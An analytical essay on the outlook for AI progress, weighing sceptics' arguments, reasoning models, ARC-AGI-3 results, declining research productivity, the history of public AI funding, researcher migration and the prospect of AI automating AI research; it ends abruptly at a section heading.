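With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, but one of 10,000 tokens would be right only about once in 22,000 attempts. On this view, language models will always fail at long pieces of work, because no realistic amount of training makes the error rate low enough.

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks recognise patterns well but can't reliably handle abstract rules. He wants to combine them with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules as ordinary software does.

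The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), based at Stanford University, asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The panel published its third report in November 2026. It credits scaling with the chief advances of the past five years but thinks scaling is now running into shortages of data and compute, which are pushing developers towards reasoning models (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in the panel's view, the next advances will come mostly from better algorithms and from letting models reason for longer, and that the models themselves may shrink.

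That headline is stronger than the panel's conclusions. The panel also thinks that if the current pace continues, the next five years will be as surprising as the last five. According to the German summary, idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026), the panel expects AI to transform more of the fields whose practitioners now consider them immune to it. The panel is predicting a change in method, which could happen without progress slowing.

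The panel's worry about compute is only partly justified. The largest known training run dates from 2025, but the world's AI computing capacity has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, and companies have moved much of it to other uses. Landymore reports that Yoshua Bengio, whose work on neural networks helped establish the field's current methods, told The Guardian there is a "clear possibility" that progress will stall, though he considers it unlikely. Bengio also said that a stall could cause a financial crash, because investors expect advances to continue at about the current pace. A shortage of ideas could therefore soon reduce funding for AI as well.

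### Were reasoning models a new idea?

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, appeared in September 2024. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, up from 12% for GPT-4o. When o1 answered each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, its score rose to 83%.

OpenAI kept its method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published one that worked, in the paper *DeepSeek-R1*. Its researchers trained an ordinary language model on problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote out several attempts at each problem, and training made the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. One version, trained without any human-written examples of reasoning, improved from 15.6% to 71% on the same exam and gradually learned to write longer solutions and recheck its steps.

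None of the main techniques was new. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, is decades old. In 2022, Google researchers showed that language models do much better at mathematics when they write out intermediate steps, and another group trained a model on its own successful reasoning.

The method needed a strong model to start from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a developer has to pay for about 10,000 attempts to find one success to reward, but ten are usually enough if the model succeeds once in ten. Scaling had produced this kind of improvement, so in this case the large engineering effort came before the new idea.

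Once DeepSeek had a strong model, training it to reason was cheap. DeepSeek put the cost at about $294,000, compared with almost $6 million for the underlying model's final training run. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments. Developers have since spent far more on reasoning training and on letting models reason for longer when they answer.

Reasoning was therefore a modest idea that opened up a new way to use compute, so the AI100 panel can treat it as a move away from scaling while supporters of scaling claim it as a success. Its effect was large either way. On Epoch AI's index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since o1, while models without reasoning have gained 6. If the whole difference is due to reasoning, the idea accounts for more than half of recent progress. That share is probably somewhat too high, because developers would have put more effort into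 ordinary models if reasoning had failed.

Extrapolating only the returns from larger models and more text would have missed this improvement. A forecaster could have correctly assumed that researchers would find some good use for the extra compute, but without knowing what that use would be.

### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC tests, which the researcher François Chollet began in 2019, are meant to measure how well a system learns something new rather than how much it already knows. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games without instructions. Players have to experiment to learn what their actions do and how to win. People can solve all the games.

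When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, AI systems could do almost nothing with it:

| Date (2026) | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March release | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The September score comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the game to the model and returns its moves. The foundation treats this score as the one to use when comparing models. The same model scored 99.9% in a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the information available to the model during a long game. The 37-point difference came from better surrounding software.

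These results count against the claim that language models can only repeat patterns from their training text. They also came too quickly for general growth in hardware to explain them. The world's AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year, which is only about 1.6-fold in six months, although a single laboratory could have increased the computing used for its newest model by far more.

Nobody outside the AI laboratories knows whether the gain required a new idea. Developers may have trained their models on thousands of similar games, which would be easy to generate because a program can check whether the player has won. That would fit the pattern of the reasoning models, which improved fastest where a program could check the answers. If so, the scores would be weaker evidence of how a model would cope with an unfamiliar office or laboratory, where the rules are less clear and nobody scores the results.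 The ARC Prize Foundation does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has general intelligence.

### Which sceptical claims survive?

LeCun's formula doesn't work well as a general argument. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so by his formula they should almost always be wrong, yet the extra writing makes them more accurate. LeCun assumed that a model can't recover from an error, but a model that checks its work can find a mistake and redo that part. His concern is still reasonable for work in which nobody notices the mistakes.

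Marcus's prediction of a wall has not come true either. A version of Google's Gemini won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 of 42 points. It worked in ordinary language from start to finish, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so it doesn't look like the hybrid Marcus had in mind. His case is stronger for AI agents that write and run programs, since the programs are symbolic, and he has said that such systems support his view.

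The experts on the AI100 panel have also had to revise their opinions. Their previous report, from 2021, expected common-sense reasoning to remain difficult, but progress in language models has since disproved this, according to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*. The models still haven't entirely mastered it. In February 2026, people asked leading models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. When the company Opper put the question to 53 models, 42 recommended walking, R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports. The question may be partly a trick, but most people would realise that they need to bring the car.

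Reliability is a stronger objection. On a test of ordinary computer tasks, agents improved from about 12% to 66.3% accuracy, but they still fail about one task in three. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* describes the gap between what models can do and what they do consistently as the main challenge for companies using AI in 2026. The gap widens when answering a question requires research. In 2025, models scored 93% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 81.2% for human experts. But when the answers had to be found by searching scientific papers, the best system scored 38.8% and experts with doctorates scored 83.5%, according to R&D World.

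These figures describe models from 2025 and early 2026, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly such scores go out of date. But OpenAI's agents were still unreliable in October 2026, when they failed more than half of the company's two- to four-hour research tasks. Their success rate had doubled in seven months, so unreliability looks more like a problem that developers are slowly reducing than a fixed limit of the method.

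Learning on the job may be a deeper problem. A model's parameters normally stay the same after training, whatever its users teach it, so it does not retain lessons from last month's mistakes as a new employee would. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, gave this as a reason for thinking human-level AI was about a decade away. Developers get around the problem by having the model keep notes and reread them later. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that managing such notes well can help a lot within one game. It is much less clear that notes can replace months of experience in a job, where much of what people learn is hard to write down.

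The sceptics' case is still strongest for physical work. According to UNU, the United Nations University, robots fail at nearly nine in ten real household tasks, and self-driving cars still need favourable conditions and remote human help. Models have trouble even with simple visual tasks. The best one in Stanford HAI's report read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. LeCun may well be right that AI struggles with such tasks because text contains too little about the physical world. But robots also have much less training data than language models, so their failures don't show that they need a new kind of AI.

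How much this matters depends on what counts as progress. The time horizon and most benchmarks measure work done on a computer, so they could keep rising for years while robots still struggled to fold laundry. In that case, a forecast that machines will do every human job would be badly wrong.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Even if the next advance needs a new idea, a large enough research effort may supply one. The economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb examined how the cost of ideas changes over time in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from a simple equation:

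**rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers**

The rate of progress described by Moore's law stayed the same from the early 1970s to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate produced per unit of effort, therefore fell to one eighteenth of its initial level, a decline of about 6.8% a year.

The economists measured effort by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so the measure includes spending on equipment as well as people. They found a similar decline in farming and medicine, and in the American economy as a whole, where research productivity has halved roughly every 13 years.

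A fall in research productivity doesn't stop progress. If the chip industry had held its research effort constant and productivity had kept falling by the same amount for each improvement, transistor counts would have kept growing, but after twenty years each doubling would have taken almost five years instead of two.

AI research seems to need its inputs to grow much faster than chip research did for the same rate of progress. Between 1971 and 2014, chip research effort grew 18-fold and transistor counts grew roughly three-million-fold, so on a logarithmic scale the results grew about five times as fast as the effort. In their model of a compute slowdown, Whitfill and his colleagues used an estimate that OpenAI's results grew 0.95 times as fast as its effort. The comparison is rough, because their estimate covers a single company and measures effort by experimental compute, which gets cheaper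 every year.

By that estimate, improving algorithmic efficiency threefold a year until 2046 would require about ten billion times as much experimental compute as today, far more than any plausible budget or chip supply could provide. If compute grew 1.7-fold a year instead, which might already be more than the electricity supply allows, efficiency would grow about 1.65-fold a year. Methods would still be some 24,000 times as efficient by 2046, compared with 3.5 billion times under threefold growth.

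The best objection to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is that new lines of research can open up as old ones stop yielding much. Engineers had few ways left to improve the vacuum tube when the transistor replaced it, and training models to reason gave AI developers new ways to make progress just as good text was becoming scarce. But Bloom and his colleagues found that research productivity was falling across the whole economy, even though new lines of research open all the time. AI researchers will therefore probably keep finding new ideas, but at irregular intervals and at rising cost. Growing research budgets can sustain this, and will be needed unless AI systems begin to do most of the research themselves.

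### Do laboratories now share fewer ideas?

A research effort also goes further when people can build on each other's results. OpenAI, for example, built its first GPT model on the Transformer a year after Google published the design. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says that commercial pressure now keeps companies from sharing some of their work as openly, and that this is one of the things slowing the field down (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

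AI developers are disclosing less about their models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures this disclosure, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Scores were low for data and computing resources, and few developers release the code they use to train their models.

There is much less evidence that this secrecy has slowed progress. Hassabis gave no figure. People at leading laboratories usually tell Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because staff change employers so often that the companies might as well publish. Reasoning models partly support this view, since DeepSeek published its recipe for one only four months after OpenAI released o1 without a recipe. But everyone could see that o1 worked, and knowing that something is possible makes it much easier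 to work out how to do it. A training trick that a company never mentions could stay hidden for longer, and rivals may spend months repeating experiments that have already failed elsewhere.

The model of research effort gives a rough estimate of how much secrecy could delay progress. Suppose secrecy wastes half of the field's experiments, which is probably too pessimistic. If experimental compute grows 1.7-fold a year, it doubles in about 16 months, making up for the lost half. The field's methods would therefore eventually be about 16 months behind where they would have been without secrecy. Over twenty years, that delay matters far less than whether research budgets keep growing.

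The commercial success of today's AI may reduce the variety of ideas that researchers explore. Albergotti suggests that this success could delay whatever comes next, because companies now use their people and chips to serve customers and improve existing products. Other approaches can do well in some specialised fields. R&D World describes a genomics model with 200 million parameters that outperformed one nearly 200 times larger. Researchers outside the big companies can afford to work on models as small as this one, but they may never find out how good a new idea is if most of its benefit appears only at a large scale.

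## How much do public research funding and scientific institutions matter?

Most researchers outside the big companies depend on public money, as nearly the whole field did before AI had customers. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) alone reportedly provided over half of the world's AI funding in the 1960s. Most of the money went to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford, which didn't have to compete for it or promise specific results.

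Governments have since made several sharp cuts and several large increases in AI funding. If public money sets the pace, the field should have slowed after the cuts and sped up after the increases.

### The end of machine translation funding

In the 1950s American agencies wanted computers to translate Russian scientific papers into readable English without human help. By 1965 they had spent $19.8 million on this, according to *Language and Machines* (1966), by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). The armed forces paid $11.9 million, the National Science Foundation (NSF) $6.6 million and the Central Intelligence Agency $1.3 million. The National Academy of Sciences had set up ALPAC, a group of scientists, in 1964 to advise these funders on whether to keep paying for the work.

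The committee found no system that could translate general scientific text. People had to correct the output of the Air Force's system, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for freelance translators. When translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month.

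According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years. He thinks only about $12–13 million was actually spent on translation research, because much of the Air Force's money probably went on computer equipment.

The committee had wanted research to continue. It recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, more than the roughly $2 million a year the agencies had been spending on translation. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's translation project, told the committee that the field lacked "considerable basic knowledge" and that nobody could guess how long it would take to get it.

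The cut also did less damage than people commonly believe. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had already ended in 1962, and Georgetown University, whose system the committee criticised, had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. The German company Siemens revived the Texas project in 1978.

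Around 1990, researchers at IBM developed a much better method: they calculated which English words most often matched which French ones, instead of writing grammar rules. By 1993 they had used about 1.8 million sentence pairs from the records of the Canadian parliament. The idea of translating statistically dates from the 1940s, but in 1966 nobody had that much digital text or a computer fast enough to process it. More funding might have brought the method forward by a few years, but hardly by twenty.

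### The Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report

The next American change restricted the purpose of funding rather than its amount. During the Vietnam War, members of Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities. The Mansfield Amendment required research funded by the military to be more closely tied to military needs. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* dates it to November 1969, while Haigh puts the decisive law in 1973. ARPA added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA, and attached more conditions to its money. The NSF took over funding for more of the basic research, but it awarded grants through competitive review, so the few laboratories that had enjoyed ARPA's informal support lost the most.

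In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. He spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40, according to *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020). In his 1973 report, he supported work on factory automation and computer models of the brain. He opposed research, mainly on general-purpose robots, that was supposed to unite the two in a science of machine intelligence.

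Lighthill was less independent than he appeared. Agar found that the council had steered him at the start, and Haigh writes that it wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, Britain's main centre for AI. Howe, who later ran the department, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that senior staff there had been quarrelling for years and that the council knew it. But the laboratory was producing results, and by 1973 it had a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts.

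Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics. The University of Edinburgh broke up Michie's school, and one of its founders, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, left for Sussex. But the smaller department that remained produced Edinburgh Prolog, a version of a programming language based on formal logic, which became important in Japan. In 1982, Roger Needham, a computer scientist who had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

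### When did the first AI winter begin?

An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse. WordDisk's *ALPAC* dates the first one from the 1966 ALPAC report, but the more common account puts it between 1974 and 1980. In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Alan Bundy, who joined Edinburgh in 1971, blames Lighthill for drastic cuts across the world.

Haigh denies that there was an AI winter in the 1970s. His main evidence is that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the leading society of computer scientists, grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The term "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during those years.

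These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Joining a society costs little, so membership figures reflect how many people were interested, not what happened to the budgets of the leading laboratories, whose staff wrote most of the memoirs. Large grants to a few places probably shrank while the field spread to many more universities. Haigh himself accepts that there was a real winter in the late 1980s, and dates its start to the collapse of the decade's large public programmes.

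### The large programmes of the 1980s

Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that would run many processors in parallel, reason by formal logic and converse in ordinary language. The project spent more than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million, over ten years. Its engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but ordinary workstations improved so fast that few people had reason to buy a specialized machine. The project's computers still couldn't converse in ordinary language. The ministry gave the software away in 1992.

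The project had a larger effect abroad. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the Stanford professor Edward Feigenbaum persuaded American politicians that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, worth about £350 million from government and industry. According to Howe, the programme allowed Edinburgh's AI department to grow from four academic staff to 15. The department had shrunk because of Lighthill's report, and its own work helped it grow again, since Edinburgh Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese plans.

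DARPA began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. The agency promised Congress military uses, including a vehicle that could drive itself across country. Its plan assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would work on a large scale once computers got faster, so the agency also paid for faster computers.

Expert systems were the most successful of these methods. Engineers interviewed a specialist and wrote down the specialist's knowledge as rules for a program to apply. The best-known one, XCON, began with 480 rules for checking customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. But the rules needed constant attention, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. If each cost $100,000 a year,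 the team cost about $6 million a year, far less than the claimed savings. Few other companies had a problem that was both narrow enough for rules and valuable enough to justify a team like that.

DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved the money to high-performance computing. Speech recognition had gone well, and some of the vehicle research proved useful later. DARPA funded work on a van at Carnegie Mellon University, and by 1989 a small neural network had learned to steer it from camera images. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples through layers of simple connected units, were unfashionable then but are now the basis of all leading AI systems.

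### Small grants in Canada

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main inventors of modern neural networks, was a doctoral student of Longuet-Higgins at Edinburgh when Lighthill's report came out. He then had trouble finding money for his research in Britain and moved to the United States. In 1987 he moved to Toronto, partly because he disliked depending on American military funding. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which gets most of its money from public sources, paid part of his salary.

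In 2004 the institute agreed to spend less than half a million Canadian dollars a year on a neural networks programme led by Hinton. The money paid for meetings and gave a few scattered researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, time to work together. Most of their colleagues thought neural networks were a dead end. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, trained AlexNet, whose victory in an image recognition contest convinced the field otherwise.

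Canada also supported reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train reasoning models. Rich Sutton developed much of the theory in Massachusetts, with early support from the US Air Force, then moved to the University of Alberta in 2003 with money from the province. One of his doctoral students, David Silver, later led the AlphaGo project at Google DeepMind.

The table compares what the programmes cost. The sums in today's money are rough.

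| Programme | Years | Cost then | In today's US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation | 1954–1965 | $20 million | $220 million |
| Fifth Generation | 1982–1992 | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Strategic Computing | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Canadian neural-network programme | 2004–2012 | up to C$4 million | $4 million |

The smallest programme had by far the largest effect, but that does not show that small grants are better. People remember this programme because it succeeded, while the thousands of small grants from the same years that led nowhere are forgotten. It also relied on hardware and data that others had paid for. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards designed for video games and learned from more than a million images that a university team in the United States had collected and labelled. Researchers were also working on neural networks elsewhere, including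 at Bell Labs, where LeCun built a network that banks used to read cheques, and at laboratories in Switzerland and Japan. The breakthrough would probably have come without the Canadian money, perhaps a few years later.

### Did the programmes lack money or methods?

The programmes of the 1980s had plenty of money for their time, and more would probably not have made them succeed. The best evidence is Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. Its founder, Doug Lenat, thought this would take about 2,000 person-years. The work has continued since the 1980s, first with funding from an industrial consortium and then at a private company, and Cyc now has 30 million rules. It never reached the point where it could learn the rest by reading.

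Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas in university and company laboratories, and start-ups sold them in the same years. The databases worked for almost any company that bought one, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the world's most successful businesses. Investors were willing to fund both technologies, so the difference in their success came from the technology itself.

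DARPA's Strategic Computing planners expected faster hardware to make existing methods work. It didn't do so for hand-written rules, but almost 30 years later it did for neural networks, with spectacular results. Nobody could have known this in 1983, when hardly anyone had trained a network with more than a few layers. Textbooks of the time show how strong the consensus against neural networks was. Elaine Rich, a leading textbook author, wrote only two sentences about networks that learn from a random start, and said that none had met with any success. A government that spends most of its research money on one method is therefore taking a large risk.

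The funding cuts seem to have shifted AI research to other countries, funders and labels more than they slowed it. Hinton left Britain, Siemens replaced the American government as a funder at Texas, and neural network researchers called their subject "machine learning" or "pattern recognition" when "artificial intelligence" had become embarrassing. In South Korea, both funding and publications rose steadily through the American AI winter, according to Communications of the ACM. But Britain did much less AI research for a decade than it could have, and some people must have left the field for good, though no one has counted them.

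All of this happened while computers were too slow for the methods that eventually worked. When hardware is the main limit on progress, cutting or increasing funding makes little difference, which is probably why the history shows such weak effects in both directions. That history is a weaker guide to a period like the present, when computing is abundant by the standards of 1985 and a new idea can have an effect within months.

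### How long does public research take to pay off?

Economists have far more data on public research as a whole than on AI research alone. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied large changes in the budgets of five American agencies since the Second World War, keeping only those that politicians had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, such as the response to the first Soviet satellite in 1957. Such clean tests are rare in AI. They estimated that non-military research had a yearly return to society of between 140% and 210%, and credited government research with about a fifth of the growth in business productivity since the war. They found no similar evidence for military research.

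Returns that high suggest that governments spend too little on research, but they don't show that more spending would speed up AI in particular, because the estimate averages over medicine, space, energy and other fields.

The gains also came slowly. In Fieldhouse and Mertens' data, productivity did not clearly begin to rise until about eight years after the funding. Other estimates of the delay vary with what economists measure. The economist Edwin Mansfield asked 76 American companies about products that had depended on recent academic research, and found an average gap of about seven years between the research and the first sale. James Adams compared scientific publications with the productivity of whole industries and found a gap of about twenty years.

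Suppose a government permanently raises its spending on AI research in 2026. If the spending takes eight years to affect AI, only the money spent before 2038 can have an effect by 2046, which is 60% of the twenty years' extra spending. The share falls to 25% if the delay is 15 years, and to zero if it is twenty.

The delays in AI cover the same range. The Canadian programme took eight years to produce AlexNet and 18 to reach ChatGPT. The training method AlexNet used had been widely known since 1986, 26 years before. Hardware can take just as long. In 1997 a group of companies led by Intel began paying three US national laboratories to develop a way of printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light, building on public research from the 1980s. The first phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019, and every leading AI chip now depends on the technique.

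Software research now takes less time to have an effect, since researchers can test an idea in days and publish it online. A public grant for a better training method could plausibly affect leading models within two or three years, while a grant for a new type of transistor probably couldn't affect the cost of computing much before 2040. Decisions made in the next ten years therefore matter most for the period up to 2046.

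### Training researchers and letting them in

Public research also trains people, which may be how governments have most influenced today's companies. Canadian public universities and grants supported the doctorate of Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI three years after AlexNet. AlexNet's three makers had all immigrated to Canada, from Britain, Ukraine and Russia. In 2013 Google bought their tiny company for $44 million, several times what the neural-network programme had cost, and most of the commercial benefit went to the United States.

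The research group MacroPolo studied the people who wrote the best fifth of papers at NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, in 2022. About 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. American AI therefore relies heavily on people whose early education another country paid for.

There is good evidence that large migrations of scientists can change the pace of a field. After 1933, many Jewish chemists fled Nazi Germany for the United States. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Fabian Waldinger found that American inventors then took out 31% more patents in the refugees' specialities, mostly because the refugees drew new inventors into those subjects.

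The evidence on ordinary work visas is more mixed. For years the United States used a lottery to distribute H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreigners, so economists could compare the employers that won with those that lost. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen found that winning had little or no effect on a company's patents. Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner looked only at start-ups and found that winners were more likely to attract investors and patented more. One explanation is that a large company that loses the lottery can hire someone else or employ the same person abroad, while a start-up often can't. If so, visas matter most for new and small employers. Neither study can measure what would happen if a country stopped attracting foreign researchers altogether.

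In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for people outside the country, initially for twelve months. Foreign students already in the United States could switch to the visa without paying it. The fee is a minor expense for a laboratory that pays a researcher $500,000 a year, but it is about a year and a half's salary for a junior researcher at a university, so the burden falls mainly on public research. The following month China introduced a visa for young science graduates that doesn't require a job offer.

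A doctorate takes five or six years, so a student who starts in 2026 can work in AI for at least 14 of the twenty years to 2046. AI researchers more often report a shortage of talent than of computing power, and funding doctorates is one of the quicker ways for a government to have an effect. The benefit shrinks if AI systems learn to do the work those graduates would have done.

### Public programmes in the mid-2020s

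American science budgets have become unpredictable. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of academic computer science, by 57% to $3.9 billion. Congress instead approved $8.75 billion for fiscal year 2026, a cut of about 3%. Even a failed proposal can do harm, because universities that are unsure of their income may admit fewer doctoral students.

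The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computers and data they couldn't otherwise afford. In 2023, a government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. In January 2024, the NSF opened a much smaller pilot that relied partly on computing time companies donated.

The Genesis Mission is more ambitious. The president ordered it in November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories. The laboratories are to combine their supercomputers and scientific data in one platform where AI systems can design and run experiments. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within ten years. The order itself provided no new money. Most of the work uses AI to advance other sciences, so it would speed up AI itself mainly through better materials, chips or power sources.

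The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted to raise €200 billion for AI from public and private investors, including €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip did the work of 2.5 H100s, one gigafactory would have about a third of the computing power that Meta's Prometheus site had in May 2026. The Commission also proposed to increase the budget of its main research programme from about €95 billion to €175 billion for the seven years from 2028, and set aside €500 million to attract scientists from abroad.

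China's government and companies spent about 3.6 trillion yuan, or $500 billion, on all research and development in 2024, but only about 7% of it went to basic research. The government's main AI plan, from August 2025, focuses more on using AI than on inventing new technology. It aims to have AI agents and similar tools in 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Public funding for AI research is small compared with private spending. The NSF has been spending a little over $700 million a year on AI. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spend that much on capital equipment in less than nine hours. Even the full National AI Research Resource would have cost, per year, about what they spend in five hours. Public money can't determine the size of the largest training runs, and no current programme comes close to changing that.

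### What industry doesn't fund

Companies pay for research whose results they can sell or keep to themselves. They have little reason to pay for ideas that most experts consider hopeless, as most did neural networks in 2004, or for results that every competitor could use as soon as they were known. Some companies have paid for both kinds of research. The leading example is Bell Labs, but it belonged to a telephone monopoly whose profits the government had guaranteed.

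Public data may be the clearest example of why public research funding matters to AI. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out since the 1950s, mostly with public money, and deposited in an open database. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost $17 billion. No company would have paid for decades of work on data that its rivals could download for free. AlphaFold's developers also needed a fair test of success, and a publicly supported contest had provided one every two years since 1994.

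Similar opportunities probably exist in other sciences, where a shortage of checkable data now limits what AI can learn. A government could pay for large, standardised sets of experiments in chemistry or materials science instead of trying to match companies' data centres. The best argument for public computing facilities is that academic groups could use them to test whether methods that look unpromising at a small scale improve at a larger one.

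### The roadmap of 2019

In August 2019, *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* set out American computer scientists' view of what the field needed. The roadmap followed workshops with about 100 researchers, and Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman led the work for the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

"A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US" sets three research priorities. "Integrated intelligence" means combining abilities such as reasoning, vision and memory in one system. "Meaningful interaction" means machines that can hold a real conversation and work with people. "Self-aware learning" means systems that can learn from few examples, know how sure they are and explain themselves. The roadmap also recommends shared public computing and data, large national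 research centres and more training for students, because companies were drawing academics away and already had the best equipment.

The roadmap's list of problems has held up well. AI systems improved at conversation and at combining abilities far faster than a twenty-year plan would suggest, but they still have trouble with reliability and with recognizing wrong answers. The roadmap was much less accurate about where progress would come from. It predicted separate lines of research on each problem, but companies instead made one kind of model much larger, and conversation, translation and programming all improved together. OpenAI had published GPT-2 six months before the roadmap appeared, and GPT-3, more than a hundred times as large, followed in 2020.

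Governments carried out only part of the plan. From 2020 the NSF set up more than two dozen AI research institutes, typically with $20 million each over five years. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource resembles the recommended shared facilities but is much smaller. The fastest progress in AI's history therefore happened while most of the recommended public programme didn't exist. This is strong evidence that such a programme wasn't necessary for the progress of those seven years. It is weaker evidence about the next twenty years, because companies were using up a stock of ideas and trained people built with public money over the previous fifty.

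## Could AI systems take over the work of improving AI?

Every AI researcher used to be a person, so the supply of research depended on salaries, universities and visas. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines might eventually do this work too. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that was better than people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

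AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that improves AI, is already well under way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Its authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, expect AI to automate most AI R&D, and possibly all of it, within a few years.

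### Which drivers would matter less?

A company can add AI researchers by running more copies of a program, whereas it has to hire human researchers from someone else or wait for universities to train them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of given ability falls tenfold. The number of copies could therefore grow 25-fold a year, compared with growth of less than 5% in the world's human research effort. At that rate, the AI workforce would grow 100-fold in about 17 months. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

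The AI workforce would also be large from the start. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one company's current computers could do the work of at least several million.

If AI systems took over this work, science policy would lose the most influence, because much of its influence comes from training researchers and admitting them from abroad. Public research on new kinds of chips would still matter. Companies would spend less of their money on salaries and more on computing. Among the technical factors, chips and electricity would become more important, since they would limit how many AI systems could do research and how many experiments they could run.

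As long as AI can do only part of the work of improving AI, the people who can do the rest become more valuable, so a visa for a leading researcher could matter more just before full automation than it does now.

Automated research could also spread beyond the biggest companies. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload would fall to about a quarter of its previous level each year, even if investment stopped growing. At that rate, computing for a research project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. A university could afford that, though companies would have better systems by then.

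### When would progress feed itself?

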